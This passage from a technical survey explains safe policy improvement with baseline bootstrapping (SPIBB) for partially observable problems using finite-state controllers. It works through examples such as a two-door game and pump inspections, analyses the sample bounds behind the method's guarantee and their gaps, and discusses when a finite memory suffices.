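SPIBB's list $\mathcal U$ now contains every combination $(x,a)$ that occurs at most $N_\wedge$ times in the log. To find the best policy that copies the baseline on this list, the algorithm uses constrained policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes the value $Q(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in pair $x$ and then following the current policy, according to the estimated model. The improvement step sets

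$$\pi(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}\psi(a\mid x) & \text{if }(x,a)\in\mathcal U,\\[2pt] \sum_{a':(x,a')\notin\mathcal U}\psi(a'\mid x) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } Q \text{ among actions with }(x,a)\notin\mathcal U,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One round is not enough, because a better choice in one pair raises the value of every pair that leads to it. The whole procedure is short:

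```
input: log D, controller (N, n0, ψ, η), threshold N∧

for each trajectory in D:
    n ← n0
    for each step (z, a, r):
        record (⟨n, z⟩, a, r)
        n ← η(n, z, a)

estimate transitions and rewards from the records
U ← all (⟨n, z⟩, a) with at most N∧ records
π ← ψ
repeat:
    Q ← action values of π in the estimated model
    for each pair ⟨n, z⟩:
        copy ψ for the actions in U
        give the remaining probability to the
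            action outside U with the highest Q
until π stops changing

return controller (N, n0, π, η)
```

Laroche and colleagues prove that this loop finds the best policy the constraint allows. The proof removes the constraint by redefining the actions. Each compound action is one freely chosen action followed by the choices copied from the baseline until the next free choice. The learner may pick any compound action, so the standard convergence theorem for policy iteration applies.

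There is also a version that does not build a model. It fits $Q$ directly to the logged steps, using for each step the target

$$r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a':(x',a')\in\mathcal U}\psi(a'\mid x')\,Q(x',a')+\Big(\sum_{a':(x',a')\notin\mathcal U}\psi(a'\mid x')\Big)\max_{a':(x',a')\notin\mathcal U}Q(x',a')\Big],$$

where $x'$ is the next pair. In a finite problem it ends with the same values. Laroche and colleagues used it to combine SPIBB with neural networks, which need approximate counts because exact states rarely recur.

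If the baseline never takes an action in a given pair, that action has a count of zero there, so the new policy never takes it there either. The update rule $\eta$ is therefore never applied to a move that the baseline could not have made.

Fixing $\eta$ is a limitation that planning methods with a known model do not need. Bounded policy iteration, for example, uses linear programming to adjust all the parameters of each node. The number of parameters per node grows with the size of the controller, and *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Hansen, 2012) speeds the method up by exploiting the fact that most of them are zero in practice. When only a log is available, changing $\eta$ during the search would relabel every step and alter every count, including those used to determine where the new policy must copy the baseline. Fixing $\eta$ keeps the labels constant, so the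 search is an ordinary MDP problem.

### The two doors, solved

This example uses a log of 1,000 games and a threshold of $N_\wedge=20$. The numbers below are calculated from the rules of the game using expected counts, and are not results from a paper. The baseline reaches a lead of one about 1.3 times per game, because a contradictory sound sometimes takes it back to level. The table shows the pairs for leads to the left, and those for leads to the right have the same counts.

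| Node, sound | Lead | Actions in the log | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| level, silence | 0 | listen 1,000 | listen |
| level, left | 1 | listen 584, open right door 65 | listen |
| one left, right | 0 | listen 149 | listen |
| one left, left | 2 | open right door 435 | open right door |

At a lead of one, both listening and early opening exceed the threshold, so the method may redistribute all of the probability. The first evaluation values listening at 4.61 and opening at −6.5, so the method moves the baseline's 10% probability of opening early to listening. In the second evaluation, the value of listening rises to 4.99 and nothing else changes, so the loop stops. At a lead of two, the log contains no listening, so the method copies the baseline, which always opens.

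The new policy's return is $-1+4.99=3.99$, compared with 2.50 for the baseline. The method corrected the baseline's mistake and avoided the policy with a return of −7.5, which had looked best when the log contained only the last sound.

An actual log would differ from these averages. Sixty-five early openings with an average reward of −6.5 should include about ten encounters with the tiger. If a log contained only two, the average would be +6.6 and early opening would look better than listening. Roughly one log in a hundred would have this kind of error on one side or the other. The method would then always open early on that side, and the new policy would earn −2.59, which is worse than the baseline. A threshold of 100 would prevent this, but it would also prevent the improvement, because 65 openings would be too few and the method would return the baseline unchanged.

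The copied decision also keeps the method from finding the best possible policy in this game, which waits for a lead of three and earns 5.16. Changing the threshold would not help with this log, because the baseline never listens at a lead of two.

### Giving the new policy more memory

The new policy can have more memory than the baseline. If the log contains complete trajectories, one can replay them through a finer controller with nodes $\mathcal M$, starting node $m^0$ and update rule $\eta'$, and use the pairs $\langle m,z\rangle$ as states. In their experiments, Simão and colleagues gave the new policy either the same memory as the baseline or one more stored observation.

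To keep track of the baseline's node, the finer controller needs a map $f$ from the new nodes to the old ones that stays correct as both memories update:

$$f(m^0)=n^0,\qquad f(\eta'(m,z,a))=\eta(f(m),z,a).$$

The baseline's action probabilities are then $\psi(a\mid f(m),z)$. A longer memory does not always satisfy this condition. For example, a controller that stores the last three sounds cannot replace one that counts the lead. The last three sounds are the same after "left, right, left" and "right, left, right, left", but the lead is one to the left in the first case and zero in the second. The simple solution is to run both memories side by side, so that each new node combines an old node with whatever the finer controller adds.

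More memory can make a large difference. Suppose the baseline is the policy from the previous section that remembers only the last sound, opens the opposite door 40.6% of the time, and earns −8.97. Suppose also that it has produced 1,000 games. If the improved policy also remembers only the last sound, the best it can do is listen once and then open a door, for a return of −7.5. But the log contains all the sounds in order, so we can replay it through a controller that counts the lead, up to ten on either side. Every controller can express this baseline, because the baseline needs no memory beyond the last sound.

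In the replayed log, openings at a lead of zero or one have a negative average reward, while those at a lead of two earn 6.68 on average. With $N_\wedge=20$, the method typically returns the policy that waits for a lead of two, which earns 3.99, even though the baseline never counted anything. The log is so informative because the baseline acted randomly, which also made it perform poorly.

With a larger memory, some situations appear too rarely in the same log for the method to depart from the baseline. The log contains about 54 openings at a lead of three on each side, reached directly from a lead of two, so in principle the method could learn to wait that long. But a player who listens again at a lead of two has a 17% chance of hearing a contradictory sound. For the pair "two left, right", the log has only about 16 cases of listening and 11 of opening the left door. Both are below the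 threshold, so the method must copy the baseline, which opens the left door 40.6% of the time. The tiger has an 85% chance of being behind that door. The estimated model includes this risk, which makes waiting for a lead of three look worse than opening at two. With 10,000 games, both actions pass the threshold, and the method will usually find the policy worth 5.16.

A controller that stores the last $k$ observations needs $(|Z|+1)^k$ nodes, because each of the $k$ slots is either empty or contains one of $|Z|$ observations. (If the current observation counts as one of the $k$, as in the paper's experiments, the node stores only the other $k-1$.) With ten possible observations and three stored ones, there are 1,331 nodes and 13,310 node-observation pairs. With four actions, there are 53,240 counts. A log of 10,000 trajectories with 20 steps each contains 200,000 steps, or fewer than four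 per count on average. Real logs concentrate on the common pairs, so these would have more data than average and many others would have none. Each additional stored observation multiplies the number of pairs by eleven.

### Baselines that are not controllers

Many modern policies are recurrent neural networks. Their memory is a vector of real numbers, which the network updates after each observation. Replaying the log through the network recovers this vector at every step, but the same vector hardly ever occurs twice, so nearly every count would be one, as with complete histories. Using the method therefore first requires a finite controller that imitates the network.

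Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build such controllers in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network in a simulator, records its behavior, and fits a controller to the recordings in one of two ways. The first uses an existing algorithm, Alergia, which arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges branches if the network's later choices are statistically indistinguishable. The second, which is new, trains another network with memory limited to a fixed number of nodes, then reads off the action and update probabilities for each node and observation. Finally, Lexpop uses the POMDP's known model to compute the controller's exact value.

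The controllers were small and usually performed only slightly worse than the neural policy. In a computer-network benchmark with 17,000 states, the neural policy scored −7.36, the five-node Alergia controller scored −8.07, and the other controller, with three nodes, scored −7.70. In a drone benchmark with 520,000 states, the probability of reaching the target fell from 0.61 with the neural policy to 0.58 with either kind of controller.

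Lexpop is a planning method and does not attempt safe policy improvement. One could still take the extracted controller $\hat\pi_\beta$ as the baseline, but a guarantee would then be relative to this controller and not to the network. The permitted loss against the network would be

$$\zeta+\big(\rho(\pi_\beta,M^*)-\rho(\hat\pi_\beta,M^*)\big).$$

In the computer-network benchmark, the term in brackets is 0.34 for the better controller, so a new policy that beat the controller by 0.2 would still be worse than the neural network. Hudák and colleagues can calculate this gap because they have the model. An offline learner can estimate the neural network's return from the average return in the log, but the controller never ran in the environment, so its return is much harder to estimate.

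Even the guarantee relative to the controller does not follow automatically, because the proof by Laroche and colleagues requires that the baseline generated the log, and here the network generated it. If the network's actions depend on details that the nodes leave out, the counts may mix different situations in proportions that depend on the network, as the two-door counts did without the lead. This problem disappears if the node-observation pairs behave like the states of an MDP. In an MDP, any policy that uses additional information has a counterpart that uses only the current state and earns the same expected return, so a controller with the right action frequencies would earn the same expected return as the network. Whether the nodes extracted from a network have this property depends on the environment, and closely imitating the network's actions does not guarantee it.

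Replaying the log is also difficult in practice because Lexpop's controllers can update their memory at random, so the log alone does not determine which nodes they visit. Always moving to the most probable next node makes replay possible, but it changes the controller, which may then imitate the network less well.

### Later methods

No method published from 2024 to 2026 appears to apply baseline bootstrapping under partial observability. The safe-improvement methods from this period work with observed states. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac et al., 2025) restricts changes to densely visited states, called decision points. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini et al., 2025) extends SPIBB to larger problems, and one version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures from the current state.

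Such methods could in principle replace SPIBB in the procedure above, because everything after the labelling step is an ordinary MDP problem. Simão and colleagues present SPIBB as an off-the-shelf component and list several of its extensions as candidates for POMDPs, including versions for neural networks and for states made up of separate variables. Methods that need less data would be especially useful, since a larger memory divides the same log among more pairs. Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed by using known relationships between transition probabilities in different states. In a POMDP, all the pairs share the same hidden dynamics, but the transition probabilities between pairs also depend on the belief in each pair, so the same relationships may not hold.

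## What does the method's guarantee say, and how much data does it need?

Simão and colleagues prove their guarantee for POMDPs in which the node-observation pairs behave like the states of an MDP. Their Corollary 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true return is at least $\rho(\pi_\beta,M^*)-\zeta$, with

$$\zeta=\frac{4\,\epsilon\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;-\;\big(\rho(\pi_I,\tilde M)-\rho(\pi_\beta,\tilde M)\big).$$

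Here $\epsilon=\sqrt{2L/N_\wedge}$ limits the error in the estimated probabilities, and

$$L=\log\Big(2^{|Z|}\cdot|A|\cdot|\mathcal N\times Z|\cdot\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

$V_{\max}$ is a known upper limit on the absolute value of a policy's expected return. $|\mathcal N\times Z|$ is the number of node-observation pairs, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|Z|$ the number of observations. $M^*$ is the true finite-history MDP, and $\tilde M$ is its estimate from the logged data. The logarithm is natural.

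The first term is an allowance for estimation error, from which the formula subtracts the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. This gain is never negative, because the algorithm picks the policy that performs best in $\tilde M$ among those that satisfy SPIBB's constraint, and the baseline is one of them. If the gain is larger than the allowance, $\zeta$ is negative and the corollary guarantees an improvement with high probability. For example, an allowance of 0.5 and a gain of 0.8 give $\zeta=-0.3$, so the new policy very probably beats the baseline by at least 0.3.

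An optimiser tends to pick policies whose value is overestimated in the model, which can inflate a gain measured in that same model. The allowance covers this error because it holds for all permitted policies at once, not just for one chosen in advance. As a result, it can be far too large in a particular case. For example, if SPIBB changes nothing, the true loss is zero, but the formula still gives the full allowance.

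### How the proof works

The proof starts with a single pair and action. The log contains some number $m$ of occasions on which the baseline took this action in this pair, and the frequencies of the next observations serve as estimated probabilities. The $L_1$ error of the estimate is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities. For $m$ independent draws from a distribution $P$ with $n$ possible outcomes, an inequality due to Weissman and colleagues gives

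$$\Pr\big(\|P-\tilde P\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\ \le\ (2^n-2)\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The term $2^n$ is the number of possible groups of outcomes. Half the $L_1$ error equals the largest amount by which the estimate overstates the probability of any group. There are $2^n-2$ groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all outcomes, and the inequality adds up the chances of a large error in each.

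The inequality gives a valid but loose bound. In the two-door game, a second sound agrees with the first 74.5% of the time. With 20 samples, the bound on the probability of an $L_1$ error of 0.5 or more is 16%, while the exact probability is about 0.7%.

The proof then adds up these failure probabilities over all pairs and actions (a union bound). SPIBB only changes the probabilities of actions with more than $N_\wedge$ samples, so the proof uses $N_\wedge$ in place of $m$. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for the error gives the $\epsilon$ in Corollary 1, after some rounding up.

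The exponent in $L$ is $|Z|$ because taking action $a$ after history $h$ can only lead to $haz$ for some observation $z$, so there is one possible successor per observation, however many histories exist. Laroche and colleagues use the number of states as the exponent, since any state might come next in a general MDP. Using their formula unchanged would make the exponent the number of histories, or of node-observation pairs.

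Finally, the proof turns errors in probabilities into errors in returns, using the argument for ordinary SPIBB. At each step, the estimated model may misjudge the immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next, each by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. With discounting, the steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so every permitted policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|\rho(\pi,M^*)-\rho(\pi,\tilde M)|\ \le\ \frac{2\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

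In the worst case, the model overestimates the new policy's value by this amount and underestimates the baseline's by the same amount. The two errors add up, which is why $\zeta$ contains a 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the 2 in this inequality is unnecessary but have no proof. Without it, the same guarantee would need a quarter of the data.

### How many samples it takes

A controller that stores the last two observations, each with two possible values, has $3^2=9$ nodes and therefore 18 node-observation pairs. With three actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the logarithm is $\log 8640=9.06$. The figures below are illustrative and come from putting these values into the formula.

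| Count threshold $N_\wedge$ | Allowance for estimation error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 76 $V_{\max}$ |
| 100 | 34 $V_{\max}$ |
| 10,000 | 3.4 $V_{\max}$ |
| 29,000 | 2 $V_{\max}$ |
| 116,000 | $V_{\max}$ |
| 11.6 million | 0.1 $V_{\max}$ |

All returns lie between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, so no policy can fall short of another by more than $2V_{\max}$. The allowance is therefore uninformative until the threshold reaches about 29,000 samples for each combination of pair and action.

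Solving the formula for the threshold shows where the large numbers come from. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, do this for ordinary SPIBB, leaving out the gain in the model because it is unknown beforehand. With the logarithm $L$ from Corollary 1, their expression becomes

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,L .$$

Higher confidence requires relatively little extra data. Lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises the count by 43%. Greater precision and longer horizons require much more. Halving $\zeta$ quadruples the count, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ rises from 400 at $\gamma=0.95$ to 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$.

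The smaller exponent reduces the required count by a factor of about 2.2 in this example, because an exponent of 18 would raise the logarithm from 9.06 to 20.2. The reduction is much greater for larger memories. In the previous section's example with ten observations and 13,310 pairs, using $|Z|$ instead of the number of pairs cuts the required count by a factor of about 430.

The two-door game shows how much data it would take to certify a real improvement. It has nine pairs, three actions and three observations (counting the initial silence), which gives the same logarithm. With $\gamma=0.95$, the baseline that counts its lead earns 1.98, and the improved policy, which no longer opens early, earns 3.30. No policy can lose more than 100, so $V_{\max}=100$. For $\zeta$ to reach zero, the allowance must shrink to the gain of 1.32, which takes about 665 million samples per pair and action.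 The baseline opens early on each side in about 6.5% of games, so the log would have to contain roughly ten billion games.

A log of 1,000 games is usually enough to find the same policy. By the estimate in the previous section, the method goes wrong with a log of this size about one time in a hundred. The guarantee requires more data because its proof assumes that every estimation error is as large as the bound allows, that all the errors favour the new policy over the baseline, and that each one lowers the return by the full $V_{\max}$, even though the two policies differ in only one decision in this game.

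The required count also depends on the choice of $V_{\max}$. The default limit is the largest absolute reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 2,000 for the two doors. This limit doesn't account for the game ending when a door opens, and using it would multiply the required count by 400.

Thresholds in published experiments are far below these values. Simão and colleagues tried values from 5 to 100. Their largest logs had 10,000 trajectories of at most 300 steps each, or at most three million steps in total. Even if every step had the same pair and action, the count would fall short of 11.6 million. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues searched for the best-performing thresholds on two fully observable benchmarks and found 10 and 7. They conclude that the safety bounds need huge amounts of data to become useful.

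Wienhöft and colleagues also call the required amount of data infeasible in practice. Even their improved bounds require over ten million samples per state-action pair in an MDP with 100 states and four actions, for $\zeta=0.1$, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.1$. Like most of this literature, they treat $N_\wedge$ as a tuning parameter. A threshold of 20 may still be safe in a given problem, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

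### Checking the argument

Simão and colleagues first state the result as Theorem 2, for the full history MDP. The formula is the same except that the number of histories $|\mathcal H|$ replaces $|\mathcal N\times Z|$. Over an unbounded horizon there are infinitely many histories, so $\zeta$ is infinite and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Cutting histories off after a fixed number of steps makes the formula finite. With pump histories of up to 90 steps, the threshold for an allowance of $0.1V_{\max}$ rises only to about 170 million, because the number of histories appears inside a logarithm. But long histories hardly ever recur, so the guarantee would apply to a policy almost identical to the baseline.

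Theorem 2 also counts samples inconsistently. Its proof needs $N_\wedge$ samples for each history and action, but the list $\mathcal U$ only ensures that many for each node-observation pair and action. Corollary 1 is the usable result because it uses node-observation pairs for both the requirement and the list.

Another gap is that the appendix by Simão and colleagues bounds only the errors in transition probabilities, whereas the argument by Laroche and colleagues also requires accurate average rewards. This requirement matters under partial observability because the reward for the same pair and action can vary with the hidden state. For example, opening a door at a lead of one yields either +10 or −100.

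The formula has room for these errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the average of $m$ independent rewards is off by $\epsilon R_{\max}$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. Transitions contribute $2^{|Z|}-2$ to the factor in front of the exponential, and rewards add 2, for a total of $2^{|Z|}$. Corollary 1 allows for $2\cdot 2^{|Z|}$, so the stated $\zeta$ does not change.

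The treatment of rarely tried actions is harder to repair. The estimated model may be badly wrong about these actions, and both policies still take them with the baseline's probabilities. Laroche and colleagues handle this with the compound actions from the previous section (a free choice plus the copied choices that follow it). Because the baseline produced the log, each logged occurrence of the free choice is also a sample of the whole compound action. The errors that matter are then in where the compound action ends and how much reward it collects on the way. This is also why the proof allows a reward error of $\epsilon V_{\max}$ rather than just $\epsilon R_{\max}$.

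A compound action may last several steps and end in any pair that the copied choices lead to, so the number of possible endings can exceed $|Z|$. Simão and colleagues bound the error for a single step and insert it into an inequality about compound actions. This works if the baseline never takes any action on the list $\mathcal U$, because every compound action then lasts one step. Otherwise, the exponent $|Z|$ appears to need a further argument. The cautious choice of exponent is the number of pairs, which corresponds to the exponent in the original SPIBB theorem. Using it gives up the factor of 2.2 in the small example and 430 in the large one.

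### Could other bounds reduce the numbers?

Wienhöft and colleagues split each transition into a chain of two-way choices, which reduces the exponent to 2. This doesn't help when there are two observations, because their expression for two successors is identical to Corollary 1. Their second bound replaces Weissman's inequality with a calculation based on the beta distribution and would lower the 11.6 million to about 7 million. Using this bound here would require an extra allowance for rewards, which they assume are known. Their proof takes the same step from single transitions to compound actions.

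Sharma and colleagues give a bound for MDPs that depends only on the number of state-action pairs with at least $N_\wedge$ samples, not on the size of the whole problem. A similar change to Corollary 1 would reduce the data requirement only slightly, because the number of pairs is inside the logarithm. This holds even for controllers with a large memory, where many pairs never occur. If only 1,000 of the 53,240 combinations in the larger example had at least $N_\wedge$ samples, the required sample count would fall by 18%.

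Another option is Soft-SPIBB, which Simão and colleagues list as a candidate for POMDPs. It allows small changes from the baseline policy in every state, with a tighter limit where data are scarce. Its published safety proof assumes that the expected uncertainty at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current uncertainty, but Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails for every discount factor in some MDPs. If a state leads to two others with equal probability, each of them gets about half the visits, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which exceeds the limit of 1.05 at $\gamma=0.95$. A controller that stores recent observations often has this structure, since each new observation divides the previous pair's samples among several new pairs.

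Scholl and colleagues repair the method by estimating returns directly. For each state and action, they average the returns that followed in the log. Their measure of uncertainty,

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\#_D(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

no longer contains the term $2^{|S|}$. The new policy must satisfy $\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi_I(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)|\le\epsilon$ in every state, where $\epsilon$ is now a limit that the user sets. It must also favour actions whose average logged return is at least as good as the baseline's. The loss is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return.

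This bound shrinks when the policy changes less, unlike the bound in Corollary 1. For the same 18 pairs and a permitted loss of $0.1G_{\max}$, it requires about 2.5 million samples of each pair if the new policy moves all the probability from one action to another, and about 25,000 if it moves only 10%. The theorem requires independent returns, so a trajectory that visits the same pair many times should contribute only one return for that pair. As stated, the theorem limits the loss but cannot guarantee a gain.

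### Samples that are not independent

All these bounds treat the samples for a pair as independent draws from a single distribution. This is reasonable if the histories that end in the same pair are alike, because the next observation then has the same distribution whatever came before. Otherwise, the samples can be strongly dependent. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) demonstrates this with an MDP of four states, two of which the learner cannot tell apart. The MDP has only one action, so the dependence comes entirely from merging the states.

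The pump example shows how serious this can be. One pump in ten is worn, and inspections are wrong 20% of the time. Suppose a controller remembers only the latest result, and the log covers ten pumps, each inspected 1,000 times and never serviced. Across the whole pump population, 38% of flags are followed by another flag. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten logged pumps is worn. In that case, the log contains about 2,000 flags, of which only about 20% are followed by another, an $L_1$ error of roughly 0.37. For 2,000 independent draws, Weissman's inequality would put the probability of an error above 0.3 at less than $10^{-38}$. The inequality fails here because the 2,000 samples come from only ten pumps and so are not independent. Inspecting the same pumps more often would not help.

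## When is a finite memory enough?

The ten-pump log misleads because the controller merges situations with different futures. A flag from a sound pump and a flag from a worn one lead to the same node-observation pair. Simão and colleagues rule out such cases in Corollary 1 by assuming that the past beyond some fixed length adds nothing. They make this precise with stochastic bisimulation, which relates states of a decision process that behave alike.

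### Histories that behave alike

Two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ are bisimilar, written $h_1\sim h_2$, if for every action $a$ they have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each class $C$ of bisimilar histories:

$$R_{\mathcal H}(h_1,a)=R_{\mathcal H}(h_2,a),\qquad \sum_{h'\in C}T_{\mathcal H}(h'\mid h_1,a)=\sum_{h'\in C}T_{\mathcal H}(h'\mid h_2,a).$$

The definition refers to itself, so it stands for the coarsest grouping of histories that satisfies both equations. (The paper's version compares the probabilities of individual successor histories. Two different histories never lead to the same longer history, so it presumably means the total for each class.)

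Histories with the same belief are always bisimilar. If pumps do not wear between inspections, "flag, clean" and "clean, flag" give the same probability of wear, so the order of the results does not matter. Histories with different beliefs can also be bisimilar, for instance if the beliefs differ only about the colour of a part that never affects costs.

Corollary 1 assumes that, for some number $k$, every history with more than $k$ observations is bisimilar to one with at most $k$. There are only finitely many of these shorter histories, so there are finitely many classes of bisimilar histories, and these become the states of the finite-history MDP. This is a true MDP because every history in a class gives the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next class. Simão and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the POMDP. The assumption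 therefore removes the obstacle that makes finding an optimal policy undecidable in general.

A sensor that reports the exact state one step late satisfies the assumption with $k=2$ if every state is possible at the start. The latest reading gives the previous state, which together with the latest action determines the probabilities for the current state, so earlier history adds no information.

Noisy observations of a lasting condition usually violate the assumption that a finite memory is enough. Longer runs of pump inspections keep producing new beliefs about the pump, and the expected benefit of servicing differs between these beliefs. The two-door game has the same problem, because every additional sound on the same side makes the player more certain.

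SPIBB sometimes doesn't need the full assumption, because it never takes an action that the baseline never took. In the two-door game, if the baseline always opens a door at a lead of two, no policy that SPIBB permits reaches a lead of three, so the beliefs at higher leads don't affect the guarantee.

### Why the belief otherwise depends on the baseline

The finite-history MDP assigns a belief $b(s\mid\langle n,z\rangle)$ to every node-observation pair. If the histories that share a pair are not equivalent, this belief is an average over them with weights that depend on the baseline, like the average rewards in the two-door game without the lead.

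*Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) illustrates the size of the effect with a machine-repair problem. In one version, a working machine breaks with probability 0.3 at each step without a repair, a repair fixes a broken machine with probability 0.3, and the sensor is wrong with probability 0.3. The policy that collects the data attempts a repair with probability 0.5 at each step. In the long run, the machine is then broken half of the time, so a "broken" reading is correct with probability 0.7.

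Now suppose that the policy repairs 90% of the time instead. By the same calculation, the machine is broken only 10% of the time, and a "broken" reading is right with probability

$$\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.3}=21\%.$$

The machine and the sensor are the same in both cases, but a controller that uses only the latest reading would learn a different model in each.

### The controller must separate different histories

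The assumption is that some finite memory is enough for the environment. It does not guarantee that the memory of the baseline, or of any other particular controller, is enough. Simão and colleagues do not draw this distinction, which is an inference from their definitions. They number the classes of bisimilar histories and use them as memory nodes, but their method takes its nodes from the baseline's controller, which may group histories differently.

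A guessing game shows the difference. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The first observation reveals it, and all later observations are blank. At every step, the agent may guess the bit or wait. A correct guess earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, and the game continues either way.

This game satisfies the assumption with $k=1$. Every history that begins with "1" has the same future as the single observation "1", and likewise for "0", so there are two classes. But a controller that stores the last five observations holds only blanks from the sixth step on. With $\gamma=0.95$, it can earn at most 4.5, because its guesses earn nothing on average from then on. A controller with one node per bit earns 20. Storing the last 50 observations only delays the failure to step 51.

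Losing reward in this way does not break the guarantee, since a baseline with the same short memory loses it too. A small change to the game does break it. Suppose that a guess ends the game, and that from the second step on both the prize and the penalty double to 2. Suppose also that the baseline behaves as follows:

- After seeing "1", it guesses correctly at once 80% of the time and otherwise waits.
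- After seeing "0", it guesses correctly at once 20% of the time and otherwise waits.
- If it has waited, it keeps waiting until its memory contains only blanks, and then guesses 0.

Without discounting, this baseline earns 0.4 on average after "1" and 1.8 after "0", or 1.1 overall. The bit is 0 in most of the games where it waits, so its late guesses are right 80% of the time and earn +1.2 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 in the estimated model, more than the certain +1 for guessing at once. With enough data, SPIBB always waits and then guesses 0, which is right half of the time and earns 0 on average.

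The changed game satisfies the assumption with $k=2$, and the failure occurs no matter how many recent observations the controller stores. A controller that also remembers the first observation avoids the failure. Its records show that waiting loses 2 after "1" and earns 2 after "0", so SPIBB guesses at once after "1" and waits after "0", which earns 1.5 on average.

The controller has enough memory if any two histories leading to the same node-observation pair have, for every action, the same expected reward and the same probability of each next observation. Because the update rule $\eta$ is deterministic, two such histories move to the same next pair whenever they receive the same observation, and the condition applies again there. The pairs then form an MDP whatever the baseline does, and the samples for each pair come from a single distribution, as the proof of Corollary 1 requires. This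 condition is slightly stronger than bisimilarity, which would let the two histories differ in observations that don't affect reward. Under bisimilarity alone, a policy that reacts to those observations could still be misjudged.

Stored observations alone may fail this test even in simple cases. With the delayed sensor, a controller that stores readings but not its own last action cannot determine how the state has changed since the reading, so its belief depends on how often the baseline chose each action.

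### Beliefs that forget

Exact equivalence is a strong requirement in a noisy environment. A weaker one is that old information matters less as new information arrives.

In a simple example, a valve switches between open and shut with probability 0.3 at each step, whatever the agent does, and a sensor reads it correctly 80% of the time. One observer starts out certain that the valve is open, and another is certain that it is shut. One step later, both see the reading "open". By Bayes' rule, the first now believes there is a 90% chance that the valve is open, and the second a 63% chance. After another step and reading, their estimates differ by at most 9 percentage points. Their starting beliefs now hardly matter, so a policy that remembers only the last few readings has nearly all the useful information.

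This property is called filter stability. (A filter is a procedure that updates a belief from observations.) Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, turn it into a bound on what a short memory costs. Take a window $w$ of $N+1$ observations and the $N$ actions between them, starting at step $t$. Let $p_t$ be the true distribution over states just before the window, given everything that happened earlier, and let $p^*$ be a fixed distribution that takes its place when the earlier past is forgotten. The error is

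$$L_t=\sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb E^{\pi}\Big[\big\|b(\cdot\mid p_t,w)-b(\cdot\mid p^*,w)\big\|_1\Big],$$

the largest expected distance, over all policies $\pi$, between the belief that uses the whole past and the belief that uses only the window. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the best policy for the window model falls short of the optimal policy for the POMDP by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t .$$

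(The paper states this for costs rather than rewards, and for a process that has already run for $N$ steps.)

Kara and Yüksel also study Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values after every step without building a model. Q-learning on windows converges if, among other conditions, the hidden state settles into a long-run distribution under the exploring policy. It converges to the solution of a window model, so the bound above applies. In the example from Demirci and colleagues, $p^*$ is this long-run distribution. The model still depends on the policy that collected the data, but with a stable filter this dependence fades as the window grows.

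Stability can come from the dynamics or from the observations. Old information goes out of date if the hidden state keeps changing at random, as with the valve, and new observations override it if they are informative enough. For a pump that never changes, for example, the majority result from nine inspections is right 98% of the time, so the agent loses little by forgetting earlier results. Kara and Yüksel note that arguments based on informative observations often show only that the error eventually vanishes, not how fast.

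The guessing game has neither property. The bit never changes and the later observations are blank, so two observers who start with different beliefs disagree forever. The game satisfies the exact assumption with $k=1$, yet no fixed-length window of recent history is enough. Filter stability concerns only recent history, but a controller can store one old fact indefinitely.

### How long must the window be?

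Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, quote a condition under which beliefs converge exponentially. It uses the Dobrushin coefficient of a table of probabilities, which measures the smallest overlap between any two rows. The valve's transition rows are $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$. The smaller entries in each column are 0.3 and 0.3, so the overlap is 0.6. The sensor's rows $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$ have an overlap of 0.4. In expectation, the distance between two beliefs then shrinks at every step by at least the factor

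$$(1-\text{transition overlap})\times(2-\text{sensor overlap})=0.4\times1.6=0.64 .$$

If there are several actions, the transition overlap is the minimum over all actions. The condition is useful only if the product is below 1. For a state that never changes, the transition overlap is 0, so the product is at least 1 and the condition is not useful.

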